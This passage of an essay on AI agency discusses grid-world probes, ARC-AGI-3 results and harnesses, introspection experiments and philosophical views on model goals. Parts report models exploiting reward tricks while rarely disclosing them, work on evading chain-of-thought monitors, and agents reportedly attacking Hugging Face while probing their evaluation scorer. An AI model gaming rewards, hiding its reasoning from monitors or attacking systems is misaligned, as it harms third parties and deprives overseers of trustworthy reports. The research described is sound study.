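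In one version, the agent needed a key to get through a locked door, and it succeeded every time. When the researchers removed the door, making the key useless, the agent still picked it up in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its suboptimal moves were towards it. When the grid had two equally short routes and a useless key lay on one of them, the agent collected the key in 67.3 per cent of runs. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned from text about games that keys help a player progress. A rat with a habit also keeps doing what was once rewarded, but this model had never received a reward from a key in these grids.

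They trained probes to decode the contents of each square from the model's internal representations. The best probe was right for about 70 per cent of squares, and it usually placed the agent and the goal within two squares of their true positions. On average, 82.5 per cent of the agent's moves were optimal on the decoded map. Of the moves that were mistakes in the real grid, 57.9 per cent were optimal on the decoded map. Some of these mistakes may therefore come from an imprecise representation of the grid rather than from a failure to pursue the goal.

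The evidence that the network uses its map is weaker than the evidence about plans in the Sokoban network. About 87 per cent of the moves were optimal in the real grid, so the real grid accounts for the agent's behaviour better than the decoded map does, and even a poor map would fit some mistakes by chance. The fit improved when Arghal and colleagues allowed several candidate positions for the agent and the goal, but more candidates also make it easier for a move to count as right. In preliminary tests, they changed the network's internal activity directly, which affected the moves only when they changed all layers at once and had no effect when they changed a single layer.

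### A game without instructions

In these experiments, the prompt explained what to do. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a set of games without instructions. The player sees a 64 by 64 grid of coloured squares and has a few keys, an undo button or a pointer, depending on the game, but isn't told what the keys do or what counts as winning. The prompt for language models includes the sentence "Your goal is to win", so the models don't have to come up with that aim, but they have to discover what winning consists of.

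If a good human player needs *h* actions to finish a level and the model needs *a* actions, the model scores (*h*/*a*)² for that level, up to a cap. For example, a model that takes 100 actions where the human takes 10 scores 1 per cent. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first is worth 1/15 of the total and the last 5/15. An agent that solved only the first level, with twice as many actions as the human, would score 0.25 × 1/15, or 1.7 per cent, for the game.

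Trying keys at random almost never works because, except for some opening levels, the designers rejected any level that a random player would solve more than once in 10,000 attempts. People do much better. The Foundation states that humans can solve all of the games, by which it means that at least two of the ten people who tried each game completed it.

When ARC-AGI-3 was released in March 2026, the best score by a language model was 0.50 per cent, from Claude Opus 4.6. With an average that low, the model could have done little more than solve some first levels slowly. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported lower scores for two newer models, 0.43 per cent for GPT-5.5 and 0.18 per cent for Opus 4.7. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) then reported 30.16 per cent for that model in July, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7 per cent in September.

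#### Why 99.9 per cent is a different measurement

Astra also scored 99.9 per cent, with a different harness. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains what each harness keeps between turns. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes the model chooses to write for itself. The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features that OpenAI designed. It also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations so the model can keep using earlier work.

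| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7 per cent and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 7.8 per cent. Many people instead compared Sol's score with the 99.9 per cent that Astra got with a different harness. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that this comparison changes both the model and its memory. Better memory had already helped Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that Sol solved all six levels of one game when it kept its reasoning, although no leading model had got past the first level on the official leaderboard.

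The 99.9 per cent score is real, but the system that achieved it had more memory than the one that scored 0.50 per cent in March. One would also expect this result from the first criterion, because an agent that loses track of what it did, and why, cannot easily connect its actions with their results. In the table, keeping the reasoning made more difference than extra thinking did. Astra did better with the adapter at no reasoning effort than with the Standard harness at maximum effort.

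A harness can also contribute knowledge. On a variant of one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored zero by itself and 97.1 per cent with a harness that researchers had designed while studying a few of the public games. On another game, it scored zero with and without the harness. *ARC-AGI-3* gives this as a reason to keep such harnesses off the official leaderboard. As with the thermostat and its engineer, the strategy may come from people, and success is then weaker evidence of what the model itself found out.

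#### What Astra's play shows

The notes that Astra wrote with the Standard harness look much like the list of effects that a planning controller needs. They record which control changes which object, where the objects are, and which actions to take in which order. In another set-up, where it could write and run programs, Astra built a simulation of a maze with moving guards and a separate program that checked the simulation's predictions against what happened.

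The number of actions supports the same conclusion. With the Provider Adapter, Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of levels. Models tended either to fail or, once they had worked out the rules, to play about as efficiently as people. ARC Prize had expected AI systems to need much more exploration than people even when they succeeded. A learner that only strengthened whatever had worked would be unlikely to show this pattern, since it would need many attempts at each level.

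These results are good evidence of action-outcome knowledge, and of adjustment towards a goal that the agent had to identify. The games are a less demanding test of strict effect sensing, because their rules are deterministic and nothing changes until the player acts. The agent therefore can't mistake outside changes between moves for effects of its own actions, although guards may move whichever key it presses. A test closer to the rat experiments would swap two controls without warning in the middle of a game and measure how soon the agent revised its notes.

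### Whether models know themselves

None of these games requires self-attribution. Astra's notes give the player's position, and GPT-OSS-20B has an internal representation of where the agent is, but a system could track "the player" like any other piece on the board, without identifying the player as itself. An agent's own past words also return to it as input in the same form as anyone else's, so their form alone doesn't show who wrote them. Several experiments test whether a model has any further information about itself.

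#### Predicting its own behaviour

In *Looking Inward* (2024), Felix Binder and colleagues asked models what they would do in an imaginary situation, such as whether they would choose a short-term or a long-term benefit, or what the second letter of their answer would be. They trained one model on records of its own behaviour to predict what it would do, and trained a second model on the same records to predict the first. If self-knowledge came only from such records, both should do equally well. Llama 3 70B predicted itself correctly 48.5 per cent of the time, while GPT-4o, a stronger model, predicted Llama correctly 31.8 per cent of the time.

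A model's advantage in predicting itself also survived further training that changed its behaviour, but disappeared with longer outputs, such as stories. The advantage suggests that the model can use something beyond an outside record of its actions. However, the model could work out what it would answer and then report the second letter of that answer, which requires no representation of itself as an agent. Similarly, two identical thermostats would predict each other perfectly if each ran its own rule.

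Siyuan Song, Jennifer Hu and Kyle Mahowald found no evidence of introspection in the 21 open models they tested for *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025). They asked each model which of two sentences was grammatical and compared its answers with the probabilities it gave to the sentences. A model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than they matched those of a very similar model.

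#### Describing a trained-in tendency

In *Tell me about yourself* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained models on examples of a behaviour without describing it. They trained GPT-4o on choices in which the riskier option was always the right answer. When they later asked the model about its attitude to risk, it described itself as bold and willing to take risks. A model trained to write insecure code described its code as insecure.

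This is closer to self-attribution, since the model applies a description to itself that nobody gave it. But training may have changed both the model's choices and how it describes itself, without the description being based on the choices. As with Botelho and colleagues' welding robot, it is also unclear whether the description guides what the model does.

#### Detecting a change inside

Jack Lindsey, of the AI company Anthropic, intervened more directly in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025). He found the pattern of activity that represents a concept, added it to the model's activity during an unrelated conversation, and asked whether the model noticed an injected thought. With the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and correctly named the concept in only about 20 per cent of trials. It had no text from which to infer the concept, so these successes are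 hard to explain as observation of its own output.

In another experiment, Lindsey put an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into the model's reply and then asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model normally said the word was an accident. When he also added the pattern for "bread" to the model's activity from before the word appeared, the model tended to say it had meant the word and invent a reason for it. The model seems to have compared what was said with a trace of what it had been about to say, similar to how an animal compares sensory input with a copy of a motor command.

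This comes closer to what Anscombe had in mind than a program that reads its own log does, because the judgement depends on an earlier internal state. The judgement can still be wrong, as it was when the model's answer described a word Lindsey had chosen as the model's own.

### What written reasoning reveals

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, but we may not be able to simply read off from it what they expect their actions to do. The reasoning does sometimes contain information that nobody asked for. When ARC Prize tested Gemini 3 on an earlier set of puzzles, its reasoning included the right colours for the numbers in the grids, although the prompt had not mentioned colours. ARC Prize concluded that the model had probably been trained on many such puzzles.

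But a model may write down what it should do and then not do it. In the block-building task, Gemini 1.5 Pro took one measurement of each block, wrote that it should probably take several, and went ahead with a tower based on the first readings.

Models also leave out what influenced them. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave models questions with and without a hint at the answer. When the hint had evidently changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek R1 39 per cent. The researchers also trained models in environments where a trick earned reward without solving the task. The models learned to use the trick almost every time, but in most environments they mentioned it less than 2 per cent of the time.

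Scott Emmons and colleagues replied in the same year, in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*, that this matters less when a task is too hard to do without writing things down. A model can use a hint without writing about it, but it may need to write in order to plan twenty moves. The model then has difficulty hiding the plan from a reader, at least without special help or training. Astra's working notes are plausibly of this kind, because with the Standard harness they were all it kept from earlier turns.

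As with rats and Sokoban networks, researchers learn more by intervening on a language model's reasoning than by reading it. In a 2023 study, *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Tamera Lanham and colleagues cut a model's reasoning short or inserted mistakes into it. The final answer changed to match on some tasks but hardly changed on others. Researchers could similarly edit an agent's note that the heater is reversed. If the agent's next command changes accordingly, the note was guiding its behaviour.

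The reasoning behind the most successful runs is often unavailable for such tests. ARC Prize could not see the reasoning that Astra retained with the Provider Adapter. Rajcic and Søgaard object that even when researchers have the full text, they have to interpret it to find an agent's goals, and different readers may find different goals.

### Whose goals they are

In *What Does ChatGPT Want?* (2025), Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman use *interpretationism*, which, like Dennett's intentional stance, attributes to a system the desires that best make sense of its behaviour. An assistant that gives useful answers on many subjects and refuses dangerous requests even when users insist is a reasonable candidate for wanting to be helpful and to avoid harm.

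Interpretationism needs some way to choose between attributions that fit equally well. "It only wants to predict the next word" is a poor interpretation of an assistant, because reinforcement learning has changed which words the assistant produces, and because it doesn't help us predict what the assistant will do when a user asks for something dangerous. The interpretation is doubtful even for the network before reinforcement learning. That network predicts words accurately, but it never had the chance to make the text easier to predict during training, so training never rewarded it for trying.

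In *Role play with large language models* (2023), Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds suggest a different description. A model that has learned from the writing of many people can continue a text in the voice of almost any character. When an assistant says that it wants to help, or that it fears being switched off, we can say that it is playing a character who wants or fears this. Shanahan and his colleagues illustrate this with a guessing game in which a model says it has thought of an object and answers questions about it. The model need not have settled on any object. If we return to the same point in the conversation several times and ask it to reveal the object, it may name different objects, each consistent with its earlier answers.

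This is a good reason to distrust a model's statements about its own goals, but it is less clear that it shows an agent is only pretending to pursue a goal. An agent that plays someone who wants a warm room will still read the thermometer, discover the crossed wires and warm the room. Shanahan and colleagues themselves warn that a model playing a threatened character could do real damage if it had access to email or a bank account. An actor who plays a thief has other aims after the play, but it is hard to say what goals a model has apart from those of its characters. The best candidate for something with goals may be a character that training has made stable across most conversations.

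Leonard Dung argues in *Understanding Artificial Agency* (2024) that we should describe a system's agency along several dimensions rather than ask whether it is an agent. These are how goal-directed and autonomous it is, and how well it can affect the world directly, plan far ahead and act for reasons. The same weights can then have different profiles in different settings. A model that only completes text affects nothing directly. With tools, it may plan and act over many steps but still have little autonomy, because it waits for instructions. This account fits mixed results, such as those of a model that corrects a disturbed action well but neglects to measure. It does not specify how much of each ability is enough for having a goal, and Dung would presumably say that there is no sharp boundary.

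One could also hold that the goal belongs to the user and that the agent is only her instrument. If she changes the prompt from 20 degrees to 12, the agent stops warming the room at once and shows no attachment to the old goal. Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, comes close to this view with the idea of *delegated agency*, in which a system acts for someone else under authority that this person can revoke. A program that writes code for a developer is an example. He counts an agent without such authority as autonomous, even if its goals came from outside.

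Ferreira's distinction is useful for deciding who is responsible for an agent's actions, but it concerns authority. Withdrawing the mandate would mean the agent was no longer a delegated one, but would not change how it senses or corrects anything. Also, not all of an agent's direction comes from the prompt. In the grid, GPT-OSS-20B kept drifting towards a useless key, although its instructions were to reach the goal square. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, concluded in August 2026 that when OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face in July, they seemed to be trying mainly to understand how their evaluation's scorer worked.

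The one who pursues a goal also need not be the one who set it. A saleswoman may get her target from her manager and drop it without regret when he sets another. Until then, she is the one who notices that sales have fallen and decides to ring more customers.
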